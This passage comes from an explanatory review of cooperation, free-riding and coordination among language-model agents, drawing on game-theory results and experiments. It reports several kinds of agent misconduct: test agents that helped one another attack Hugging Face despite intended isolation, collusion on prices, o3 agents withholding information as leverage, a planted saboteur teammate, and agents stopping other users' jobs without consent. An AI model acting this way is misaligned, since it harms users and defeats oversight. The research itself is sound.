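A developer can avoid much of the dispute because changing a model's training changes how all its instances behave. If those instances play only with one another, even causal decision theory favours training them to contribute. The disagreement returns when different users write the instructions, because each user's prompt affects only that user's agent.

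### How models respond to reported similarity

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how language models act on such information. They instructed nine models to maximise their own points in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in *CoopEval*. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 per cent, and that the other agent had received the same information. They collected ten decisions from each model at each similarity level.

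They also worked out a theory of what an agent should do if it treats the similarity score as the probability that another agent would join it in changing its strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation pays above 50 per cent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a similarity score, the models behaved in different ways:

- **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B** always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.
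- **Claude Haiku 4.5** cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of its decisions, but stopped cooperating at higher levels.
- **GPT-5.4 mini** defected at every level.
- **GPT-4o** chose more or less at random, with slightly more cooperation as similarity rose.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of the models that cooperated expected to gain by it. When a separate model labelled their reasons, maximising one's own payoff appeared throughout, while concern for the joint payoff was mostly absent. The argument that similar agents will reach the same decision became more common as the reported similarity rose. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason as causal decision theory recommends, treating the other agent's choice as separate from its own. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to view evidential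 decision theory more favourably.

Changing the payoffs had roughly the effect that the theory predicts. When the researchers increased the benefit of a partner's cooperation, which lowers the similarity needed for cooperation, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once similarity reached somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent.

Cooperation fell sharply when Kundu and colleagues added a third player, testing five of the models in a public goods game with k = 1.5. Only Gemini still cooperated at high rates, and it did so when similarity was at least 60 per cent. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated in more than 42 per cent of their decisions, and Gemma cooperated only at 100 per cent similarity. Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

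The theory doesn't explain this decline, because the break-even point is again 50 per cent, which is q* for this game. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50 per cent similarity, both of the other players would join a contributor only a quarter of the time. But a contributor also benefits when just one of them joins. On average one does, and the contributor then earns the same as if everyone had defected. A model that considers only the case in which everyone joins would overestimate the similarity needed to break even.

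The smaller gain from cooperating may also have contributed. At 60 per cent similarity, an agent that expects the others to defect unless they join it gains 0.2 points by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 0.1 in the public goods game. The experiment didn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the number of players, and it didn't include groups larger than three.

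### What makes a similarity score credible

A similarity score gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if it predicts how the other agent will act in the dilemma. The models often failed to check this. Kundu and colleagues told them the score came from one of ten tests, including comparisons of random coin tosses and die rolls. Of the five models, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random tests as uninformative, and even they sometimes cooperated when the reported score was 100 per cent.

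The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation. When the same information was given as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at zero difference and Claude always defected. Some models also cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

The researchers then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to four tests. When the scores were based on how often two models agreed on expert-level exam questions, the models averaged 1.02 points in the prisoner's dilemma, barely more than the 1 point for mutual defection. With scores from a test of moral choices, they averaged 1.73 of a possible 2. When the models instead read one another's exam answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and averaged 1.62, even though their exam answers were no more alike than before.

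Agents that accept weak evidence of similarity are easy to exploit. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate them with fabricated scores. For example, a user could make an agent appear to be a copy and instruct it to defect. Sharing a model may also not be enough for cooperation. As Kundu and colleagues report, Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) found that cooperation depended on whether agents expected the other to reason in the same way, not on whether both used the same model.

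### Cooperation against the principals' wishes

Agents that cooperate with one another can harm the people they work for or outsiders. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents that represent competing firms and jointly manipulate prices. For the agents, this may be a public goods game in which each gives up some sales to keep prices high, so anything that helps copies cooperate could also help them collude.

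In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing helped one another attack the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the others, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. They ran on more than one model, but many of the roughly 1,200 agents were instances of the same one. Many also shared an aim, so the incident doesn't show whether they helped one another because they were copies.

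## Rewiring, when agents can choose whom they deal with

Assortment lets cooperators earn more than defectors. A network can produce it by limiting each agent to a few neighbours. Agents can also produce it themselves by *rewiring*, which means cutting a link to one partner and forming a link to another.

### Fixed networks

Suppose every agent has z neighbours. A cooperator pays c for each neighbour, who receives a benefit b, while a defector pays and gives nothing. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues showed that selection favours cooperation on a fixed network if

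b/c > z

A single cooperator then has a better chance of taking over the population than an agent whose behaviour has no effect on its success. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, a cooperator has this advantage when each agent has two neighbours, but not four.

The rule assumes that at each step a random agent drops out and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves, with better chances for those with higher payoffs. When a cooperator and a defector compete, cooperating has reduced the cooperator's payoff by cz. But neighbours have often copied one another, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector and receives b more. Its average payoff is therefore higher than the defector's if b exceeds cz. The rule also assumes that payoffs affect the competition only slightly and that the population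 is much larger than z.

Other kinds of copying change the result. If a random agent chooses between its own strategy and its neighbours', favouring those that earned more, b/c must exceed z + 2 for selection to favour cooperators. If high earners reproduce more often and each copy replaces a random neighbour, selection always favours defectors. Cooperation might therefore survive if users occasionally reconsider their agents and look at their neighbours' results, but not if the owners of successful agents impose those agents on random neighbours.

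On uneven networks, the threshold stays close to the average number of neighbours as long as all agents reconsider their strategies equally often. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, the threshold falls if well-connected agents reconsider less often than others. Even so, it is high where agents have many links. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, give the example of a network of film actors with 30 links each on average. Helping would have to bring more than 30 times what the helper gives up.

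### People and language models on the same networks

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested whether the shape of a network affects cooperation among people. They had 625 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 others play on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. If both players cooperated, each earned 7; a lone defector earned 10, and all other outcomes paid nothing. These payoffs don't reduce to a single cost and benefit, so the experiment can't test the exact threshold. But theory predicted high cooperation, especially on the uneven network.

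Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the experiment with language models. They tried nine open-weight models on the lattice and continued with Llama 4, whose average cooperation came closest to people's. The table gives average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets. In the reshuffled versions, the researchers changed every player's neighbours at random each round.

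| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

People cooperated at similar rates on the two fixed networks, and so did Llama. A likely reason is that people didn't copy high earners, although the theory assumes they do. Their chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round and on what they had done themselves.

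Llama's group averages followed the human pattern of an early decline and then a steady level, though they were 8 to 9 points lower on the fixed networks. Some of this agreement is expected because the researchers picked the model for it. Individual agents behaved differently from people. On the lattice, Llama's agents varied much less than people did, and after cooperating, their response to their neighbours' behaviour differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. After defecting, they responded in the opposite direction. Replacing a fifth of the agents with programs that chose at random reduced the 39-point difference to 25. A simulation can therefore reproduce a group's average but poorly predict how its members would react to a new rule or incentive.

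The shape of the network had more effect in two other experiments. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 reinforcement learners on each of 300 fixed networks. Agents played the prisoner's dilemma with random neighbours and saw each opponent's last move. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its opponent's by 5. Most runs ended in complete mutual defection when any two agents had more than a 20 per cent chance of being neighbours, or about six neighbours each. Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule gives a similar threshold of five neighbours, although these agents learned from their own rewards and did not copy others. Son and colleagues explain that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy several times in a row, so it has less to gain from a partner that returns cooperation.

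Random shortcuts between distant parts of the network also led to more defection, even in some networks where agents had four neighbours on average, which satisfies the rule. Mutual defection rose above 90 per cent in some runs where the average distance between agents was less than three links. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster along short paths.

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, also found that shortcuts reduced cooperation among 50 language-model agents with assigned personalities. On a network with a few highly connected agents, changing the personalities of the best-connected tenth raised cooperation from 28 to 67 per cent. Part of this increase came directly from those agents' own choices, because they take part in many of the games. In two-player games, agents described as "feeling" types cooperated 76 per cent of the time and "thinking" types 22 per cent. Qiu's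 agents could treat each neighbour differently, whereas Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' agents had to choose one action for all their neighbours, so they couldn't single out a defector for retaliation.

### How rewiring changes the payoffs

Agents that can cut links can respond to a defector without harming their other partners. In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* (2006), Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak showed that fast rewiring has the same effect as multiplying each payoff by the fraction of time that the corresponding link exists.

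Suppose two agents without a link form one after seven days on average. A link between two cooperators lasts 63 days, while a cooperator drops a defector after three. Links between cooperators then exist 63/70, or 90 per cent, of the time, and mixed links exist 3/10, or 30 per cent, of the time. If helping costs 1 and brings 3, the effective payoffs are these:

| An agent's act and its partner's | Payoff while linked | Time linked | Effective payoff |
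|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Cooperates with a defector | −1 | 30% | −0.3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Defects against a defector | 0 | any | 0 |

Here, rewiring turns the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the partner does, into a coordination game, in which each agent does best by matching its partner. Defecting is still the best reply to a defector, but cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, because it earns 1.8 and defecting earns 0.9. Cooperators earn more than defectors once they make up over a quarter of the population. Below that share, copying still favours defectors.

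In general, the game changes in this way if

(time linked to a cooperator − time linked to a defector) / time linked to a cooperator > c/b

where both times are those of a cooperator. In the example, the left side is 2/3 and the right side is 1/3. Agents could be slower to drop defectors and still meet the condition, as long as mixed links existed less than 60 per cent of the time. Pacheco and colleagues point out that the condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule.

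Rewiring lets cooperators earn more in total by giving them more deals, even though a lone defector among them earns 3 per deal and the others earn 2. Users who compare agents by total earnings would choose a cooperator, but users who compare profit per deal would choose the defector and undo the effect of rewiring.

### How fast agents have to rewire

The calculation assumes that agents change partners many times before anyone changes strategy. Santos and colleagues simulated both processes together. In their model, an agent is satisfied with a link if its partner cooperates. A dissatisfied agent may redirect the link to one of its partner's other neighbours, and the Fermi rule makes this more likely if the agent earns more than the partner. Picking a defector's neighbour makes sense because defectors also look for cooperators. Agents need to know only about those they have links with, so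 the information each needs doesn't grow with the population.

The simulation had 1,000 agents with an average of 30 links each. Helping took 1 point from the helper and gave 2 to the recipient. Cooperators eliminated defectors once agents rewired links about four times as fast as they changed strategies. On a fixed network with the same average number of links, the benefit would have had to exceed 30 points. When agents had more links, rewiring had to be faster still, because they had more links to defectors to replace.

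Pacheco and colleagues also varied the two speeds, in simulations of 100 agents that started with half cooperating. As the relative speed changed roughly tenfold, outcomes shifted from what they expected on a fixed network to what they expected with fast rewiring. But their text and their graph's caption contradict each other about which process is faster in this range, so Santos and colleagues' figure is the better guide.

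*The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* describes an arms race in which cooperators and defectors both evolve to change partners more quickly. Defectors end up faster because at least one side is dissatisfied with every link they have, while cooperators settle into lasting relationships. The defectors' constant search for new partners prevents cooperators from eliminating them.

Experiments with people also support fast rewiring. In *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (2011), Rand, Arbesman and Christakis let participants make and break links between rounds. Cooperation stayed high when participants could do this often, but declined when they could do it only rarely, when links were fixed, and when the researchers reshuffled links at random. Random reshuffling also went with lower cooperation in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment, so the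 benefit comes from choosing partners rather than from the change itself. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* concludes that partner choice can sustain cooperation in both small and large populations.

### Reinforcement learners that choose partners

Son and colleagues also let their 32 learners choose partners. In each round, every agent picked one of the other 31 based on those agents' last one, five or ten actions, depending on the version, and the two played a prisoner's dilemma. Agents learned both whom to choose and how to play. Mutual cooperation became common in all three versions. Agents that mostly exploited others were rarely chosen, so they played few games besides the ones they started.

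Knowing more about partners sometimes slowed the spread of cooperation. Mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds when agents saw only one of a partner's past actions, but took about 100,000 when they saw five or ten, because exploiters could then tell unconditional cooperators from those that would retaliate.

Adding each partner's identity to a record of one past action reduced mutual cooperation to below 30 per cent. An exploiter then had to learn only how to treat its chosen victim, whereas a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against many different agents. When the record held five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent again. These agents couldn't refuse a partner that had chosen them. If they could, victims could escape, and identity might help them more than it helps exploiters.

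Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, trained agents to decide when to cut links. The simulation had 50,000 Q-learners with an average of four links each, and agents could act differently towards each neighbour. An agent that had cooperated with a defector could cut that link, and agents that mostly cooperated looked for others that did the same. Agents received a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + D for exploiting a cooperator and −D for being exploited.

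When agents could rewire in every round, over 90 per cent of actions were cooperative for most values of D up to about 0.18. When they could rewire only every 100 rounds, cooperation dropped sharply, especially for D above 0.15. It partly recovered when they could rewire every 10,000 rounds, but only when D was low. Weng and Lee suggest that agents with a long wait learn more about the value of each relationship before deciding, while those with an intermediate wait have too little experience and cannot leave a partner quickly.

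These dilemmas were much milder than the one Santos and colleagues studied. The cost of helping is D and the benefit is 1 + D, so at D = 0.18 the benefit is 6.6 times the cost. Every value of D that Weng and Lee tested, up to 0.3, would satisfy Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule for four neighbours even without rewiring, so Weng and Lee's results don't show that learned rewiring can sustain cooperation when helping costs a lot relative to its benefit.

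At D = 0.18, agents following a simple rule also reached almost full cooperation when they could rewire every round. They cut links with a fixed probability of 10 per cent and always reconnected to a cooperator. This rule lost its advantage as chances to rewire became rarer. Agents that learned when to cut links but reconnected at random kept cooperation high at most rewiring intervals, apart from the drop at 100 rounds.

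### Language-model agents that keep, drop or add links

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2025), Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues studied groups of eight language-model agents over 16 rounds. Each agent started with $1.00. To cooperate, it paid 5 cents for every partner, and each partner received 10 cents. After each round, agents could keep or drop an existing link, or add a new one, based on what the other agent had just done. The researchers used four small models: Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3.

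When all eight agents used the same model, Mistral agents always cooperated and Llama agents did so at least 86 per cent of the time. Phi-3 agents cooperated 32 to 43 per cent of the time, and Gemma agents 19 to 76 per cent, depending on the starting network. The number of links increased in the cooperative groups and decreased in the Gemma groups, which is consistent with agents dropping defectors.

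In mixed groups, two agents used each model:

| Starting network | Links per agent at the start | Links per agent at the end | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world (clusters with some shortcuts) | 6.25 | 6.5 | 66% |
| With hubs | 3.5 | 5.75 | 70% |
| Random | 2.5 | 5 | 76% |

Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation on the random network to its structure. But that network also started with the fewest links, so the experiment can't separate the effect of structure from the effect of the number of links. With only seven possible partners, agents on the small-world network started with links to nearly everyone and had little room to choose.

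We also can't tell how much rewiring contributed, because no group had fixed links, and Mistral's agents might have cooperated without it. Instructions made a large difference. Cooperation was 65 per cent with neutral prompts, 89 per cent when agents were told to maximise their own wealth, and 93 per cent when they were told to maximise society's. Agents told to pursue their own wealth may have cooperated to keep their partners, or may have misjudged which choice would earn them the most. Running the same prompts with fixed links would help distinguish these explanations.

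### Shared pools, new names and newcomers

Rewiring protects cooperators only if they can refuse to deal with a defector. The agents at the lake can stop talking to one that overfishes, but it can still take fish. The firms that check a software library can't cut off a free-rider if anyone can download the library. They could refuse to work with it on other projects, but that would help only if it needs them there.

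Members can instead leave the group if they can set up another pool. With k = 2, three contributors who share a pool with one defector earn 1.5 each. If they start their own pool and k stays the same, they earn 2 each. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, Wu and colleagues found that whole populations could become cooperative even at low multiplication factors if agents could avoid groups made up mostly of defectors. But the new group must be able to keep the defector out, which the firms could do by sharing a private version of the library, while the agents at the lake would need a second lake.

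A defector can also return under a new name. In the worked example, a cooperator drops a defector after three days and takes seven days to link to it again. If new names cut that wait to one day, the link between them exists 75 per cent of the time, and the effective payoff from exploiting a cooperator rises from 0.9 to 2.25. That is more than the 1.8 from mutual cooperation, so defecting is again the better choice. The two payoffs are equal when the wait is two days.

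Agents could make new names useless by refusing all strangers, but honest newcomers would then never find a first partner. Each agent also has good reason to accept strangers. With one exchange a day, an agent gains 126 from a link to a cooperator over the link's 63 days, and loses 3 from a link to a defector before cutting it. Accepting strangers is therefore worthwhile even if only one in 40 cooperates. This creates another social dilemma, because each agent gains by accepting strangers quickly, but if all do so, defectors can change names and keep defecting. A deposit of more than 9 for each new link would cancel what a defector gains in three days, but it would also keep out newcomers that can't afford it.

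Unreliable agents can lose partners even if they intend to cooperate. Suppose agents cut a link after a single failure and need ten rounds to find a replacement. An agent that fails in 1 per cent of rounds has a partner 91 per cent of the time, while one that fails in 10 per cent has a partner only half the time. The less reliable agent would still bring its partner an average of 1.7 per round, compared with 2 from an agent that never fails, so excluding it makes both worse off. When agents in Weng and Lee's simulations could rewire only every 100 rounds, cooperation fell most among those with few links, because they had few other partners to fall back on.

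## Free-riding and lost effort on a common task

If one company owns all four agents that check the software library and rewards each for the total number of faults found, the agents have no conflict of interest, unlike agents trained on separate rewards. The team may still find fewer faults than it could. An agent may withhold help as if it had its own goal (a failure of motive). Training may not show an agent what its own work added (a failure of credit). Or all the agents may work hard on the same part of the code and leave the rest unchecked (a failure of coordination).

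### Lazy agents

Suppose the team's score is the sum of the agents' independent contributions, which vary equally from round to round. Each agent's contribution then accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in the score with 4 agents, but 1.6 per cent with 64. The rest is noise that hides the effect of the agent's own effort.

Suppose working hard raises an agent's contribution by one standard deviation. For the effect on the team's shared reward to reach three standard errors, a team of 4 needs about 72 rounds in which the agent works hard and 72 in which it doesn't. A team of 64 needs about 1,152 of each. If the agent's reward depended only on its own contribution, 18 of each would be enough.

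Until the agents have played enough rounds, what each one learns depends heavily on luck. If three agents have a good round while the fourth does nothing, the shared reward makes the fourth more likely to do nothing again. Once some agents work well, a clumsy attempt by another can lower the team's score, so it learns to try less. Researchers call an agent that adds almost nothing but receives the full team reward a *lazy agent*. Unlike a defector in the public goods game, a lazy agent would earn more by helping.

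*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) documents free-riding in a pair of language models trained together with the ReMA method. One agent plans how to approach a problem and the other carries out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank steps, which left the work to the planner and led to wrong answers. The researchers measured how much each agent's steps changed the reasoning that followed. Relative to the planner's, the reasoning agent's influence was much lower after training than before, so the training seems to have caused the free-riding. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies only partly solved the problem.

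The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists lazy agents among five recurring failures in training teams of LLM agents. Another is that a lead agent rewarded for running helpers in parallel may start helpers that do nothing useful.

### Working out what each agent added

An agent's *difference reward* is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent. In the table, agents A to D find 5, 3, 4 and 0 faults, and the score counts each fault once. In the last column, A also found all of B's faults, so the team's score is 9 instead of 12.

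| Agent | Faults found | Shared reward | Difference reward | Difference reward if B repeats A's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

With the difference reward, the lazy agent D no longer earns anything, and the others' luck no longer affects what an agent learns about its own work. It also keeps the agents' interests aligned. The team's score without B doesn't depend on what B does, so anything that raises B's difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount.

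An agent that repeats another's work earns as small a difference reward as an idle agent. The low reward gives it a reason to find different work, but doesn't show that it was idle. By contrast, in a chain where one failure ruins the result, removing any one agent would reduce the score to zero, so each agent's difference reward is the whole team score, with all its noise.

Scoring the team without B is easy if a log lists who found which fault. Otherwise the designer has to rerun the team without each agent in turn, which takes 64 extra runs per round for a team of 64. In the additive example, difference rewards cut the number of rounds needed by a factor of n, but the extra runs cancel out that reduction.

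Two other methods avoid the extra runs by learning from past rounds. *Value decomposition* learns a value function for each agent so that the values together predict the team's score. Each agent then chooses the action with the highest value under its own function. The simplest version adds the values, so it can't represent a fault that counts only once when two agents find it. A *counterfactual baseline* holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts the average score expected from the actions the agent might have taken instead. A model called a critic predicts these scores, so the credit given to each agent is only as accurate as the critic's predictions.

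Recent work adapts these ideas to language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses difference rewards to discourage free-riding. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) replaces a single message and lets the rest of the team continue from that point. This works because the agents communicate through a shared text, so copying the text up to that message recreates the situation. *COSAC* (2026) introduces a method for agents that act in a fixed order. The method doesn't use a critic, because critics become harder to maintain in larger teams. Its regret, roughly the reward lost during training compared with the best possible behaviour, was 17 per cent lower than with the best comparable method on science questions, and 61 per cent lower than with one such method on Python coding.

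More precise credit doesn't always help. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each examine one region of a scan and send their findings to another agent, which combines them. Difference rewards gave slightly worse clinical results than a shared reward. When the researchers removed a regional agent, the combining agent was in a situation it hadn't trained for and partly compensated for the gap, so the reward measured this reaction as well as the removed agent's contribution. The researchers conclude that a shared reward is enough for short, structured tasks like this one.

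### Withholding help that costs nothing

Agents that have not been trained on a task may also fail to help each other. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten copies of a model work on tasks that each required several of 100 pieces of information. A public directory showed who held each piece. Agents could request pieces and send them at no cost, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue, although its own revenue came only from the tasks it submitted.

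A simple program that requests everything it needs, sends whatever others request and submits at once completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why the models fell short, the researchers let software take over either the requests or the replies. The table shows output as a share of the program's:

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
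|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

These are all 2025 models, and their general ability didn't predict their results. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information when asked but was bad at requesting it and at submitting its tasks. o3 was bad at sharing information. Its agents explicitly planned to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39 per cent of their recorded thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 agents did so in none of theirs.

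The evidence that o3-mini agents withheld help is weaker. They answered 95 per cent of the requests they received when the agents made their own requests, yet output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests. Yadav and colleagues attribute the shortfall to withheld or delayed help. But the software asked every listed holder for every missing piece, so the agents may have had more requests than they could handle, and the test can't distinguish this from unwillingness to help.

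Paying senders a bonus of 10 per cent of a task's value nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the program's. Three lines of instructions on what to request, send and submit doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Those lines also told agents to send what others requested, so the improvement doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini had been unable or unwilling to cooperate.

### Games as a test for teamwork

A developer might want to screen models with quick games before building a team from them. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six economic games. The same models then analysed data and wrote scientific reports in four successive teams that drew on one budget. Another model scored the reports from 0 to 1 on accuracy, quality and completeness.

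Only one game predicted worse results on all three measures: accuracy, quality and completeness. In it, two groups of five agents draw on a pool of 200 units. Each agent can withdraw up to 10 units to improve its own work, and a group's output depends on the product of its members' quality and on what remains in the pool. If both groups produce enough, every agent earns 20 units minus what it withdrew. After adjustment for model size and benchmark scores, models that withdrew one standard deviation more than average wrote reports that scored 0.02 lower on accuracy, 0.16 lower on quality and 0.23 lower on completeness.

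Withdrawing more can benefit everyone in this game, so it isn't always selfish. If all ten agents withdraw 5 units, both groups fail and everyone loses 5. If all withdraw 6, both succeed and everyone earns 14. Larger withdrawals waste the pool only above 6 units, and a model's average doesn't show whether its agents withdrew more than that.

The public goods game was a poor screening test because models that contributed more to their group's pool wrote reports of higher quality but lower accuracy and completeness. The study included 17,388 runs of the scientific task, but each model had only one set of game results, so the comparison is based on just 41 models. The statistical analysis also doesn't account for other differences between models, which probably makes its estimates look more certain than they are.

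### Coordination without a conflict

A group can fail even if every agent wants the same result and works for it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had GPT-4.1 agents each name a number, aiming for a sum that matched a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 57 and ten agents each name 5. If they all respond to "too low" by naming 6, the sum jumps from 50 to 60. They can hit the target only if they don't all respond the same way.

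Each additional agent cut the odds of success by about 8 per cent, so the odds were about 63 per cent lower for 15 agents than for 3. More randomness in the models' answers improved the odds, probably because it kept the agents from all making the same correction.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar failure on a shared job queue. With no other way to coordinate, agents flooded the system with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

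Agents with a common goal may also fail to pool what they know. In another of these experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

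How much coordination matters depends on whether agents need one another's work. When 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws, one agent missing a flaw didn't hinder the others' searches. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. In the directories searched by both this group and agents working separately, the two found about as many flaws per token. Building a game together was harder. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 code changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on common files and merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, even when most changes were merged.

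Conflicts are most likely when each agent knows only part of what the code must do. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), some cases had requirements that contradicted each other. A single agent passed 98 per cent of these cases when it had the tests and all the requirements, while agents that worked in parallel and each knew one requirement passed 38 per cent.

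### When one member works against the team

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, studied teams with a member that talks like a colleague but undermines the work. Four copies of GPT-5.4 mini, each with its own job, had three minutes to make soup in a simulated kitchen. In some episodes, one copy had hidden instructions to misbehave in about 30 per cent of its actions. It either promised one thing and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left ingredients in awkward places, which caused delays later.

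The other agents blamed the right player in 88 to 97 per cent of episodes, but didn't always say what was wrong. They named the player and described the problem in one message in 61 per cent of episodes with broken promises, 54 per cent with job-taking and 31 per cent with misplaced ingredients. Recovery from the three problems followed roughly the same order. Because the bad member's behaviour never changed, the others could recover only by working around it. But a broken promise is easier both to describe and to work around than a misplaced ingredient, so the better messages may not have caused the recovery.

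Heo and colleagues gave agents a stronger instruction to identify who was causing a breakdown. This raised output from 2.7 to 4.8 soups in teams where one member misplaced ingredients, but lowered it from 8.0 to 5.0 in teams with no bad member, because agents mistook ordinary delays for misconduct and interrupted one another to complain. With a gain of 2.1 soups and a loss of 3.0, the stronger instruction is worthwhile only if at least 59 per cent of teams contain a member who misplaces ingredients. That threshold may vary between kitchens, since the averages with the weaker instruction over all three layouts were closer together than 2.7 and 8.0, at 4.7 and 7.4.

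### One agent per user or one for everyone

Agents on a common task often serve different users, which combines problems of coordination with the conflicts of earlier sections. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user has an agent with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5:

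| What the agents share | Measure | Coordinator | Team that can communicate | Team after the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token budget for overnight jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
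| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | 95%, 92% |
| A group order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice as often as the team | About half as often as the coordinator | 79%, 72% of failed runs succeed when repeated |

In one budget scenario, four users' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. That could cover, for example, all 40 of one user's launch tests and half of another's ten experiments. Every job starts automatically, so unless agents cancel some early, the budget runs out while many are unfinished. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved only 7 per cent of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

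Agents in larger teams were less likely to act to prevent this. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. An agent that does nothing leaves its user's jobs running at the others' expense, which has the same effect as greed, whatever the reason for the inaction. Some GPT and Qwen agents intervened too freely instead, and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher.

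Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points. With 4 or 8 users, a leader told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator. The instructions may explain part of that advantage, because all the leaders were told to put tokens where they would do the most good, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. But in Anthropic's game-building groups, making one agent the chief executive changed little.

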